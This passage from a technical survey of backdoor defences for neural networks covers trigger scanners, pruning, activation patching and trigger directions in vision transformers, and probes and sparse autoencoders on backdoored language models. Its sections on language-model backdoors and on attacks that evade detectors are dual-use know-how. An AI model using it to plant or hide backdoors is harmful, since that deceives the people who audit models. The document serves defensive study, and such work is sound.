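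Their method takes a victim class $V$, a target class $T$ and a trigger found by another scanner. It splits the model at a late layer, with $g$ computing the activations up to that layer and $h$ the prediction from there on. It then looks for the smallest mask $M$, with one value between 0 and 1 per channel, that exchanges the two labels:

$$h\big(g(x_V)(1-M)+g(x_T)M\big)=T, \qquad h\big(g(x_V)M+g(x_T)(1-M)\big)=V.$$

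Where $M$ is 1, the two images fully swap activations, and where it is 0, each image keeps its own. The swap must work in both directions because a model can switch from $V$ to $T$ either when features of $T$ appear or when features of $V$ disappear. A one-way swap could detect only one of these changes. In one clean model, the one-way masks for the real class difference and for a natural trigger shared only one channel, while the two-way masks overlapped substantially.

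Ex-Ray computes one mask, $M_1$, between clean images of the two classes and another, $M_2$, between victim images with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i}) > \beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big).$$

For five channels, let $M_1 = (1, 1, 0.4, 0, 0)$. A trigger with $M_2 = (0.8, 1, 0, 0, 0.2)$ has an overlap of 1.8 with $M_1$. The smaller of the two vectors' sums is 2, so the ratio is 0.9. A trigger with $M_2 = (0, 0.2, 0, 1, 1)$ has an overlap of 0.2 and a smaller sum of 2.2, so its ratio is about 0.09. With a threshold $\beta$ of 0.5, the first trigger would count as natural and the second as planted.

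The search for masks can get stuck in a poor solution, so two masks may differ even when the trigger is natural. Ex-Ray therefore also uses each mask to swap activations in the other pair of image sets. If both masks exchange the labels at least 80% of the time in both directions, Ex-Ray also treats the trigger as natural.

Liu and colleagues applied Ex-Ray to the triggers found by ABS and Neural Cleanse. The table shows three of the tests with patch triggers, before and after adding Ex-Ray.

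| Scanner and TrojAI model set | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 71% → 88% |
| ABS, round 4 | 137 → 105 | 355 → 53 | 44% → 86% |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 180 → 127 | 332 → 73 | 48% → 73% |

Accuracy rose by 17 to 41 percentage points across all the tests with ABS and by 25 points with Neural Cleanse. These gains came entirely from fewer false alarms, and in the three tests shown, Ex-Ray wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the backdoors that the scanners had found. The gains also look larger because most of the models were clean. Calling every model clean would have scored 67% in the round-2 test with ABS and 78% in round 4, where ABS alone scored lower. Liu and colleagues had also given ABS a generous size limit, which produced many natural triggers for Ex-Ray to remove.

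Simpler comparisons produced much of the improvement. One used occlusion to pick the most important neurons, then compared their activations on triggered images with those on clean images of the target class. It reached 85% accuracy with ABS in round 2 and 83% in round 4. Swapping activations did a little better, which supports the idea that the neurons separating two classes matter more than those important to either class alone.

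Ex-Ray fails when a planted trigger resembles the difference between the classes. In one model, the victim and target signs differed strongly in border color, with one red and the other white. The attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural. Ex-Ray also fails when two classes are so alike that almost any small disturbance changes the label, because the disturbance may not involve the same channels as the real difference.

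Attackers can exploit the same weakness by training a model so that triggered images have activations similar to those of target-class images. At the strongest attack setting that left the model usable, ABS with Ex-Ray detected the backdoor but also flagged 65% of clean models. The attack lowered the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images from 89% to 82%.

### Pruning as a test of location

Pruning permanently removes a neuron, usually by setting its output to zero for every image. It is mainly used to repair models, but it can also test where a backdoor is located. If removing a few neurons disables the trigger while accuracy on clean images stays the same, the backdoor probably depended on those neurons.

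Fine-Pruning (2018) removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, on the theory that backdoor neurons stay inactive until the trigger appears, and then retrains the model on clean data. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (2021) instead searches for small changes to each neuron's weights that cause the most errors on clean images. In a backdoored model, these changes tend to make the model predict the target class even without a trigger, so the method removes the neurons most sensitive to them.

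Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) rank channels by their highest activation. A small patch may activate a channel at only one position, which raises the peak much more than the average. For example, a 7 by 7 map with one value of 10 and zeros elsewhere has a peak of 10 but an average of about 0.2, so ranking by average would place it below a channel with a value of 1 everywhere. Cheng, Xu and Liu found that backdoors changed the peak more than they changed measures that combine all positions, and that pruning channels by peak lowered the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high.

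An auditor trying to locate a backdoor should measure the attack success rate (ASR) after pruning but before retraining. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues) reports that retraining on clean images, without pruning, cut the ASR of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 8%, but left the ASR of another attack almost unchanged at 99.9%. If pruning and retraining together remove a backdoor, the pruned neurons may therefore have had little to do with it. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen neurons is a useful control.

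Pruning also works poorly when the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary recognition, because removing those neurons lowers accuracy on clean images. If defenders select neurons by their response to a stand-in trigger, the real trigger may use different ones. This happened in the face model that Neural Cleanse tried to repair. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved, and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

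### Prototype-guided defence

Amula and colleagues retrain the model in a way that discourages activations from moving towards the target class. Their 2025 method doesn't require anyone to identify particular neurons. It uses a small set of clean images to calculate a typical activation vector for each class, called a prototype, in the last convolutional layer. If $P_c$ is the prototype of class $c$ and $P_t$ that of the target class, the direction to avoid is

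$$V_c = P_t-P_c.$$

The target class comes from a scan with Neural Cleanse. For an image of class $c$ with activation vector $a$, the method then calculates

$$L_p = \|a-P_c\|^2, \qquad L_s = \cos\big(\nabla L_p,\,V_c\big),$$

and adds $L_s$, multiplied by 10, to the ordinary training loss. The gradient $\nabla L_p$ points from the prototype towards the image, so the penalty is high when the image lies on the target's side of its own class. With $P_c=(0,0)$ and $P_t=(4,0)$, an image at $(1,1)$ has a penalty of 0.71, and one at $(-1,1)$ has −0.71.

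This only makes sense if triggered images move roughly towards the target's prototype. Amula and colleagues compared the two directions in a small ResNet and found that they agreed closely in the last of the three layers examined. The method needs no triggered images, and it worked on several kinds of trigger.

| Dataset and trigger | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
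| CIFAR-10, patch | 89% → 1% | 92% → 91% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 93% → 5% | 93% → 86% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 98% → 2% | 90% → 89% |
| Celebrity faces, sunglasses | 86% → 5% | 93% → 72% |
| Tiny ImageNet, blended | 96% → 14% | 57% → 42% |

The losses in the last two rows are large, and the main results don't include how often triggered images regained their correct label. A variant that takes its directions from a reconstructed trigger did worse on face masks, leaving an average ASR of 57%, versus 3% with the prototypes. The masks came in several designs, which probably made them hard to reconstruct as one pattern.

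The results are better evidence about repairing the backdoor than about locating it. Retraining changes weights throughout the model, so a low ASR afterward doesn't prove that the backdoor originally acted along $V_c$. To test that, an auditor would have to keep the weights fixed and change the activations along that direction.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Ablating a component can have little effect even when that component contributes a lot to the output. McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct contribution to the output of a language model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with the effect of ablating that layer. They expected the effect of ablation to be at least as large, because ablation also disturbs later layers, but for most layers it was smaller. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution and made up for part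 of the loss, which they call the Hydra effect.

Suppose a component contributes 6 points to the target logit, but removing it causes a later component to add 4. The total effect of the removal is then only −2, and the auditor may wrongly rule the component out. Measuring the direct effect, with later components held fixed, would reveal the full 6-point contribution. The evidence for such compensation comes from a language model recalling facts, so it doesn't establish how often image models compensate for a damaged backdoor.

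A small effect from ablating a component doesn't prove that other components compensated for it, either. Khemais constructs examples in which patching any single component flips the decision but ablating any single one doesn't, simply because the components are redundant and without any of them reacting to the change. Ablating components in groups can reveal that a set is necessary, but it can't distinguish redundancy from compensation. To do that, the auditor has to check whether the remaining components' activations changed.

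### Activations that no image produces

Interventions can also put the network into states that it would never normally reach. Neurons in the same layer often respond to the same image features, so their activations rise and fall together. If two neurons are always both at 0 or both at 8, setting one to 0 and leaving the other at 8 creates a combination that did not occur in training. A large change in the output may then reflect the unfamiliar input to the next layer rather than the neuron's usual role.

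The benign neuron in the ABS digit classifier had a similar problem, because it seemed influential only at activations that no image reached. Trigger reconstruction guards against this by requiring an actual image. Patching takes each value from a real input, so the individual values are realistic, but the combination of patched and unpatched values can still be unnatural.

Patching part of a layer's activation vector may also change a model's behaviour through a route that the undisturbed model doesn't use. Khemais cites earlier work in which patching along a chosen direction did this and still passed the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency. An auditor who has searched many directions for one that flips the label should therefore check that the trigger itself moves activations along that direction.

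### Patching an image region layer by layer

The effect of a patch can also depend on the layer where it is made. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, study visual shortcuts in image classifiers, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it. They run the model on an image with the cue and on a matching image without it. At each layer in turn, they replace the activations at the cue's position with those from the second image. In a transformer, this means replacing the tokens for that part of the picture.

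They measure how much of the cue's effect disappears. If $x^-$ is the image without the cue and $z_c^{(l)}$ is the predicted class's logit after patching layer $l$, the score is

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x)-z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x^-)}.$$

With a logit of 15 for the original image and 3 for the image without the cue, an early patch that gives a logit of 4 scores 0.92, and a late patch that gives 14 scores 0.08. Wang and Lu also calculate what share of the difference between the two runs remains at the cue's position. This share starts to fall while patching still works. Deeper in the network, patching that position stops working too, because the cue's influence has spread to other parts of the representation.

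The same thing could easily happen with a planted trigger, although Wang and Lu did not test any. The [CLS] token may pick up the trigger's signal several layers before the one an auditor patches. Patching the tokens under a yellow square at a late layer would then change nothing, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the square is harmless. Repeating the patch at every layer would avoid this mistake, and the depth at which it stops having an effect would show roughly where the signal leaves the trigger's position.

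## The trigger as a direction inside a vision transformer

Ablating neurons one at a time works best when a few of them carry the backdoor. In a vision transformer, the trigger's signal may be spread over all the numbers in a token's vector, so studying a direction in activation space is more useful. Karayalçin and colleagues measured the trigger's direction in dozens of backdoored vision transformers, then added it, subtracted it and removed it from the weights. They computed the direction from a known trigger in every case, so their experiments explain how a backdoor works but don't help find an unknown trigger.

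### Why single neurons are a poor unit

In a convolutional network, the non-linear function acts on each channel separately, which gives individual channels a special role. The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no such role. Attention layers and the layers between them, called MLP layers, read from the stream and write to it through matrices. Someone could rotate the stream's whole coordinate system, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves almost identically with different values in every coordinate. Nothing ties a feature to one of them. A model can also learn more features than the stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap. (Neurons inside the MLP layers do pass through a non-linear function, but each writes its result to the stream along a direction of its own.)

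Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the trigger adds the vector (3, 4), which is 5 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A later layer that measures the signal along that direction gets 5. If an auditor removes the trigger's effect on the first coordinate, the later layer still gets 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Setting the coordinate to zero would also damage every other feature that uses it. The standard base-size vision transformer has 768 coordinates per token, and if the direction is spread evenly over them, zeroing one removes less than 0.2% of the trigger's signal.

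### Computing the direction

Take a set of clean images and add the trigger to a copy of each. If $x^l$ is the activation vector of a clean image at layer $l$ and $x_t^l$ that of its triggered copy, the trigger direction is the average difference over all $N$ pairs:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \big(x_t^l - x^l\big).$$

Averaging cancels changes that vary from image to image. If the differences for two pairs are (4, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (3, 0), which keeps only the change they share.

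Karayalçin and colleagues computed two versions of the direction, one using only the [CLS] token and one using the vectors of all tokens joined end to end. The second version can hold a different change for each position. It contains 151,296 numbers, 768 for each of the 196 image patches and the [CLS] token.

The models came from BackdoorBench, a public collection. Each had 12 blocks and was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned. The triggers included BadNets patches, blended patterns, SSBA, WaNet, BPP, input-aware patterns and TrojanNN, a patch optimised to activate particular neurons. All the poisoned images had wrong labels, so the results don't cover clean-label attacks. The averages below include only the 33 models whose trigger worked on at least 90% of images.

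### Steering and weight orthogonalisation

Karayalçin and colleagues first used steering, which means adding the direction to a clean image's activations or subtracting it from a triggered one's. Their second intervention changes the weights so that the model can no longer write along the direction at all. Let $\hat r$ be the direction scaled to length 1. Every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes

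$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W.$$

For any input $a$, the new output is $Wa$ minus its component along $\hat r$. If $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a layer would have output (5, 5), the component is 7. The edit subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. Karayalçin and colleagues edited the initial embedding and the output matrices of all attention and MLP layers, since any unedited layer could still add the trigger's signal. They borrowed this method, called weight orthogonalisation, from a study of how language models refuse requests.

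| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | All 33 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the real trigger | 97.6% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Clean images sent to the target class by adding the direction at [CLS] | 59.3% | 62.1% | 89.0% | 67.6% |
| The same, at all tokens | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Triggered images corrected by subtracting it at [CLS] | 22.8% | 19.7% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| The same, at all tokens | 70.6% | 39.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
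| ASR after the weight edit | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Triggered images classified correctly after the edit | 84.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% | 64.7% |
| Clean accuracy before and after the edit | 95.4% → 93.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 82.8% → 82.0% |

Adding the direction at all tokens worked almost as well as the trigger itself. Subtracting it was much less effective, especially at the [CLS] token. One likely reason is that the image tokens still carry the trigger, and later attention layers can copy it back to [CLS]. Tuning could also improve the steering results. Karayalçin and colleagues didn't adjust the strength, and they used one layer per model, chosen because the two success rates combined rose most there from the previous layer.

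The weight edit doesn't have this problem, because it acts at every layer and token and removes however much of the signal is there. It brought the ASR below 5% for every attack except the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, where the ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% in the model with 5% poisoning.

### Damage to the target class

The edit changes clean accuracy only slightly, but it can sharply reduce recall for what appears to be the target class, meaning the share of its clean images that the model still recognises. In the paper's appendix, recall in the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning falls from 90% to 0% for TrojanNN, from 75% to 14% for WaNet and from 73% to 38% for BPP. Overall accuracy barely reflects these drops because misclassifying every image in one of 100 classes lowers it by at most one percentage point.

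A model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero, whether or not the edit affected the backdoor. Correct predictions on triggered images don't show that the edit removed the backdoor either, because a model that can't predict the target class predicts the class with the next-highest logit, which may often be the correct one. A useful control would be to set the target class's logit to a very low value and count how many triggered images the model then classifies correctly.

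The evidence is better on Tiny ImageNet, where the edit separated the backdoor from its target class in two models. With 10% poisoning, the attack success rate fell from over 99% to below 1% in both models, while target-class recall fell only from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN and from 94% to 90% for SSBA.

### Where the direction appears

For fixed triggers such as patches and blended patterns, steering all tokens works best in the earliest layers. This is not very surprising, because a transformer turns image patches into tokens with a linear map, so adding the average difference at that point has the same effect as adding the average pixel change to the image. For a fixed patch, that comes close to pasting the trigger onto the image. A blended cartoon covers the whole image, but each token encodes a different piece of it, so no single feature yet represents the trigger at this depth.

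A warp changes pixels differently in every image, so the changes mostly cancel out when averaged. Accordingly, for WaNet, BPP and input-aware triggers, steering all tokens in the early layers gave a lower attack success rate than the real trigger.

At the [CLS] token, steering has almost no effect in early layers. Its success then rises sharply within two or three layers, once the token has picked up the trigger's signal. The rise comes earlier for WaNet, BPP and SSBA than for fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that subtle triggers leave small traces the model can detect in each token separately, whereas to detect a fixed trigger it must recognise particular shapes at particular positions.

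The depth depends more on the kind of trigger than on the dataset. For SSBA, the effect at [CLS] began around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. The pattern also held in two other transformer designs, DeiT and Swin, which Karayalçin and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet. Steering the summary vector worked only in the last few layers for a BadNets patch, but from the middle layers for WaNet. (Swin has no [CLS] token, so they averaged its tokens instead.)

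### What adversarial perturbations do to the direction

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a small change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. It takes repeated steps along the gradient and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, here 8/255. Earlier work on convolutional networks had found that these changes often make the model classify clean images as the backdoor's target class. If this held generally, an auditor could identify the target class without knowing the trigger.

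In vision transformers, how often PGD sends clean images to the backdoor's target class depends on the trigger. On CIFAR-100, the share was 29% to 41% for BPP models but only 0.2% for models with blended triggers. If errors were spread evenly across classes, it would be about 1%. BadNets and WaNet models reached around 5% at higher poisoning rates, but PGD sent similar shares to some other classes too.

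Karayalçin and colleagues also compared the perturbation's effect on [CLS] with the trigger direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table gives the average similarity at layer 6 for CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning.

| Trigger | Images that moved to the target class | Images that moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| BPP | 0.80 | 0.23 |
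| WaNet | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| BadNets patch | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Perturbations that reach the target class mostly do so through the backdoor for BPP and WaNet, but not for the patch, probably because a change this faint can't imitate a visible square. For the patch, the similarity between the perturbation's effect on activations and the trigger's rises only near the output, where all images that the model assigns to the target class have somewhat similar activations.

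PGD restored the original class of triggered images in about 20% to 50% of cases. In the later layers, the activations moved strongly against the trigger direction, often even when the image ended up in a wrong class. An image has to move away from the target class to get any other label, so this movement is weaker evidence that PGD undoes the trigger specifically.

### The same direction in convolutional networks

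In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) computed the direction in the same way for two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. In a ResNet-18 backdoored with a BadNets patch, they gradually moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along this direction. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

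They then looked for other image changes that use the same direction. For each image, they searched for a perturbation that maximises

$$J(x) = -\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y_t\big) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), \hat r\rangle,$$

where the first term rewards the target class $y_t$ and the second rewards features $\varphi(x)$ that lie further along the direction. Two repair methods, BAN and NAD, had cut the original trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 7% and 21%. The new perturbations still worked on 63% to 87% of images. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed the trigger and left the backdoor in place.

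That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The search could change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the limit in the PGD experiments above, and perturbations of that size can often make even a clean model predict a chosen class. The main results don't include the same search on clean models. Agreement with the trigger direction adds little support, since the search optimises for it. Abad and colleagues found that the direction, passed through the final layer, raises the target class's logit and hardly affects the others. Near the output, the trigger direction may therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary evidence for the target class.

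Their PGD results also differ from those for transformers. In their WaNet model for CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD sent only 1% of images to the backdoor's target class, compared with about 38% in the transformer with the same poisoning rate. An auditor therefore can't assume a model is clean just because PGD doesn't push images toward one class.

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) subtracted the trigger direction from a running model's activations to correct its answers without retraining. They computed the direction from 100 image pairs at each of five depths in ResNets. As in transformers, the best depth depended mainly on the attack. For WaNet images, subtraction worked best at the third depth and poorly at the first two. At the best depth, accuracy on triggered images came within 1% of clean accuracy in more than half of the tests. In the worst case, an input-aware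 trigger on traffic signs, it reached 84.1%, compared with 97.5% on clean images.

### A detector that needs only the weights

Subtle triggers reach the [CLS] token early, which suggests a way to detect them without any images. In a clean model, early layers should mostly write low-level visual features to the residual stream. If an early layer writes strongly in the direction that the final layer maps to one class, the model may contain a shortcut to that class.

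Karayalçin and colleagues take the row $c_i$ of the final layer's weights, which produces the logit of class $i$, and multiply it with the output matrices $W_l$ of the first $n$ layers. The class's score is the number of entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$s_i = \sum_{l \le n}\sum_j \mathbb{1}\Big[\big|(c_i^{\top} W_l)_j\big| > t\Big].$$

They then compare the two highest scores:

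$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\sigma,\,t)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest. A value above 3 flags the model and names the top class as the target. If the highest scores are 40 and 6 and the standard deviation is 2, $Z$ is 17. With scores of 7 and 6, it would be 0.5.

The detector doesn't need the trigger and takes about a minute per model. It detected WaNet and BPP for many combinations of $n$ and $t$. SSBA was borderline, with fewer working combinations, and the method failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. That failure fits the layer results, because a patch's signal reaches [CLS] only in later layers.

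An auditor would have to choose $n$ and $t$ without knowing the attack, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for clean models. Karayalçin and colleagues also expect that an attacker who controls training could evade the detector fairly easily.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders in language models

Researchers have tested finer tools for reading a model's activations mainly on language models. One such tool, a linear probe, scores an input by how far its activations lie along a chosen direction. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 backdoored language models, using the difference between average activations when the backdoor was active and when it wasn't, which is close to the definition of the trigger direction. At the best layer, the probes distinguished inputs that set off the backdoor from other inputs with an average AUROC of 0.935. This score doesn't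 measure how well they distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

To check that the probes weren't just recognising the trigger's last word, the researchers also tested them against inputs containing only that word. Probes at the model's input then did no better than chance, but performance rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off after the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the attacker's text came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. Training these probes also requires having the trigger.

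A sparse autoencoder doesn't need examples of the trigger, at least in principle. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions $d_j$ and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Most of the amounts $h_j$ are zero for any given input. The directions are called features, and ideally each one represents a single recognisable thing. One of them might represent the trigger.

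The TrojAI team compared two models that answer questions about a text, one clean and one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of 12 layers and checked whether the trigger changed which features were active on nearby neutral words, such as years and city names. In several layers, the active features overlapped less in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But the same happened with "talkative", a harmless control word, so the result was inconclusive.

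A feature that responds to the trigger may have little effect on the model's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger phrase. Features in the attention layers could identify triggered prompts perfectly, yet removing or adding them hardly affected the output language. Changing features in the residual stream had more effect. In the larger model, removing a selected group reduced French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to ordinary prompts produced French in 89% of cases. For German, removing features stopped the switch completely, but adding them seldom caused it.

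They also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, as an auditor would have to. Some of the features could switch the model to French or German in more than 90% of cases. These features seem to control the output language in general, and did not reveal how the trigger switches it.

The way an attacker poisons the data may also change how a model represents the backdoor. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the 60 most influential features in wrong-label and clean-label attacks on language models. In wrong-label attacks, 27 to 35 of these features were active mainly when a backdoored model received the trigger. In clean-label attacks, 10 to 16 were, and more of the effect came from features that also serve ordinary purposes. Resetting the features to reference values lowered the ASR to at most 10.8% in most wrong-label tests and at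 most 15.4% in most clean-label tests. If image models behave similarly, a single direction might describe clean-label backdoors less well than the backdoors Karayalçin and colleagues tested.

### Estimating the direction without the trigger

An auditor who has some triggered images, but no clean copies of them, can still estimate the direction. Ahlers and colleagues subtract the average activations of unrelated clean images from those of the triggered ones. This works poorly if the two sets show different things, because if all the triggered images are stop signs, for example, part of the difference will represent stop signs. They therefore add a second estimate, which compares each triggered image with a blurred, noisy or compressed copy of itself. Such damage tends to weaken a trigger more than the rest of the image, so the difference should point along the trigger direction. The final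 estimate is a weighted average of the two. The auditor doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, but someone must already have identified images that contain it.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) better suits an auditor of a finished model because it uses only clean data. For each class, the method finds the smallest change to the internal activations that moves any clean input into that class. It flags the class whose change is unusual in size, then retrains the model with that change to remove the backdoor. The method applies the idea behind Neural Cleanse to activations instead of pixels. It has a similar weakness when an attacker targets several classes, because the outlier test assumes only one target.

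The smallest such change may reflect only a resemblance between two classes, as in searches over pixels, rather than the trigger's own direction. In March 2026, after both of these papers had appeared, Karayalçin and colleagues listed an automated search for the direction in vision transformers without the trigger as future work. Even with the correct direction, an auditor would have to search for an image pattern that moves the activations along it.

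## Whether searching through internal features finds triggers that pixel search misses

WaNet's warp changes each pixel in a way that depends on the picture, so no fixed mask and pattern can describe it, and Neural Cleanse can at best find a substitute. The change inside the model may be much more uniform across pictures. If the model has learned to recognise the warp, some of its activations must respond to it whatever the picture shows.

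Three methods build on this idea. FeatureRE and UNICORN search for a change to the image while constraining its effect on the activations. BAN instead disturbs the model itself, without searching for an image change.

### FeatureRE

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, began by studying models whose triggers they knew. In the last convolutional layer, they picked the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered images produced similar activations in these neurons, and clean images did not.

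FeatureRE looks for such a group of activations without knowing the trigger. It needs the model's weights and about ten clean images per class. Let $g$ compute the activations up to the last convolutional layer and $h$ the prediction from there on. The search has two unknowns: an image-to-image network $F$, which turns a clean image into a candidate triggered one, and a mask $M$ over the activations. For a target class $y_t$ it minimises

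$$\ell\Big(h\big((1-M)\odot g(x)+M\odot t\big),\,y_t\Big),\qquad t=\underset{x'}{\mathrm{mean}}\ M\odot g(F(x')).$$

The method is a form of activation patching. It replaces a clean image's masked activations with the average that $F$'s images produce, then measures how close the model comes to predicting $y_t$.

Three limits keep the search from finding trivial solutions. $F$ may change the image only slightly, the mask may cover at most 5% of the activations, and the masked activations must be similar across images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25. If a candidate warp gives one channel activations of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 on three images, the standard deviation is 0.08, well within the limit. Another change that gives 2, 8 and 14 has the same average but a standard deviation of 4.9, so the search penalises it.

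Each round updates $F$ and then $M$, for up to 400 rounds, and K-Arm's scheduler picks which class to work on next. FeatureRE flags the model if overwriting the masked activations makes it assign more than 80% of clean images to the target class. An Ex-Ray-style comparison then filters out natural triggers. The 80% test uses the overwritten activations, not images made by $F$, so flagging a model doesn't guarantee that the search has found an image change that activates the backdoor.

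### UNICORN

A trigger that is complicated in pixels may be simple in another representation. A faint wave pattern covers a whole picture, for example, but it amounts to a change at a single frequency. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, therefore let the search learn the representation along with the trigger:

$$\tilde x = Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x)+m\odot \Delta\big).$$

The network $P$ converts the image into the new representation, the mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ change part of it, and the network $Q$ converts the result back into an image. If $P$ and $Q$ returned their inputs unchanged, this would be Neural Cleanse's formula.

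With so much freedom, the search could turn any picture into a picture of the target class. UNICORN therefore requires that $Q$ undo $P$ almost exactly, that the mask cover at most 10% of the new representation, and that the changed picture score at least 0.85 on SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity. It also adds an internal term to the loss:

$$\ell\Big(h\big(M\odot g(\tilde x)+(1-M)\odot g(x')\big),\,y_t\Big)+|M|,$$

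where $x'$ is a different clean image and $M$ covers at most 10% of the activations. If $\tilde x$ is a triggered dog and $x'$ a clean ship, the model should still predict the target class when it receives the dog's masked activations and the ship's remaining ones. When Wang and colleagues did this in a model with a known patch trigger, using 100 clean images, the model predicted the target class 95% of the time.

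UNICORN flags a model if the reconstructed trigger moves more than 90% of images into one class. Unlike FeatureRE, it applies this test to actual images. A scan takes 2.7 times as long as with Neural Cleanse.

### BAN

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each neuron's weights and offset by factors close to 1, chosen by gradient to cause as many mistakes as possible on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the factors can differ from 1 by up to 30%, so a weight of 2 can become anything from 1.4 to 2.6. A clean model's mistakes should spread over many classes. In a backdoored model, strengthening the backdoor is an easy way to cause mistakes, so they are concentrated in the target class. Adversarial Neuron Pruning relies on the same effect. Because this step changes weights, it isn't strictly an intervention on activations.

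Repeated runs gave rather different results, so BAN adds a second step that does work on activations. It splits the features that enter the final layer with a mask $M$:

$$\min_M\ \ell\big(h(M\odot g(x)),y\big)-\ell\big(h((1-M)\odot g(x)),y\big)+\lambda|M|.$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $h$ is just the final layer. The first term keeps the features that the model needs for correct answers inside the mask, and the second leaves the features that lead to wrong answers outside it. BAN then runs clean images through the disturbed model, passes on only the features outside the mask, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one class. In a small four-layer network, the backdoored model assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, compared with 419 for the clean model.

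BAN is fast because it needs no separate search for each class, but a small change in the penalty $\lambda$ can greatly change the size of its mask. In one example, the mask had 96% of its maximum size at $\lambda = 0.7$ and 7% at 0.8. Xu and colleagues use 0.75. An auditor can see this drop without knowing whether the model is backdoored, but would have to look for it again on every new kind of model.

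### Tests by the developers of FeatureRE and UNICORN

Both papers tested 20 clean ResNet-18 models and 20 backdoored ones for each trigger, all trained on CIFAR-10, using ten clean images per class. The table shows how many models each method flagged. The FeatureRE paper has a matched comparison with ABS, which stimulates single neurons. Each paper used a different Instagram filter as its colour filter.

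| | ABS (FeatureRE paper) | K-Arm (FeatureRE paper) | FeatureRE | Neural Cleanse (UNICORN paper) | K-Arm (UNICORN paper) | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Colour filter | 13 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| WaNet | 11 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 3 | 2 | 19 | – | – | – |
| Clean models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Searching internal features offers no gain over pixel search on patch triggers. The gain is very large on filter and input-aware triggers, while on warps the pixel searches already catch almost half of the models. ABS falls in between, probably because it looks for filters using a simple colour transformation instead of a patch.

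FeatureRE also detected eight of ten clean-label models and four of five models backdoored with SSBA, whose trigger is a faint pattern that differs for each image. Wang and colleagues suspect that clean-label attacks are harder to detect because their trigger features mix with ordinary ones. An attacker can cause this mixing on purpose. When Wang and colleagues trained models so that the backdoor's effect depended on the rest of the image, FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, and the models' accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 87%.

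### The same methods on 360 models

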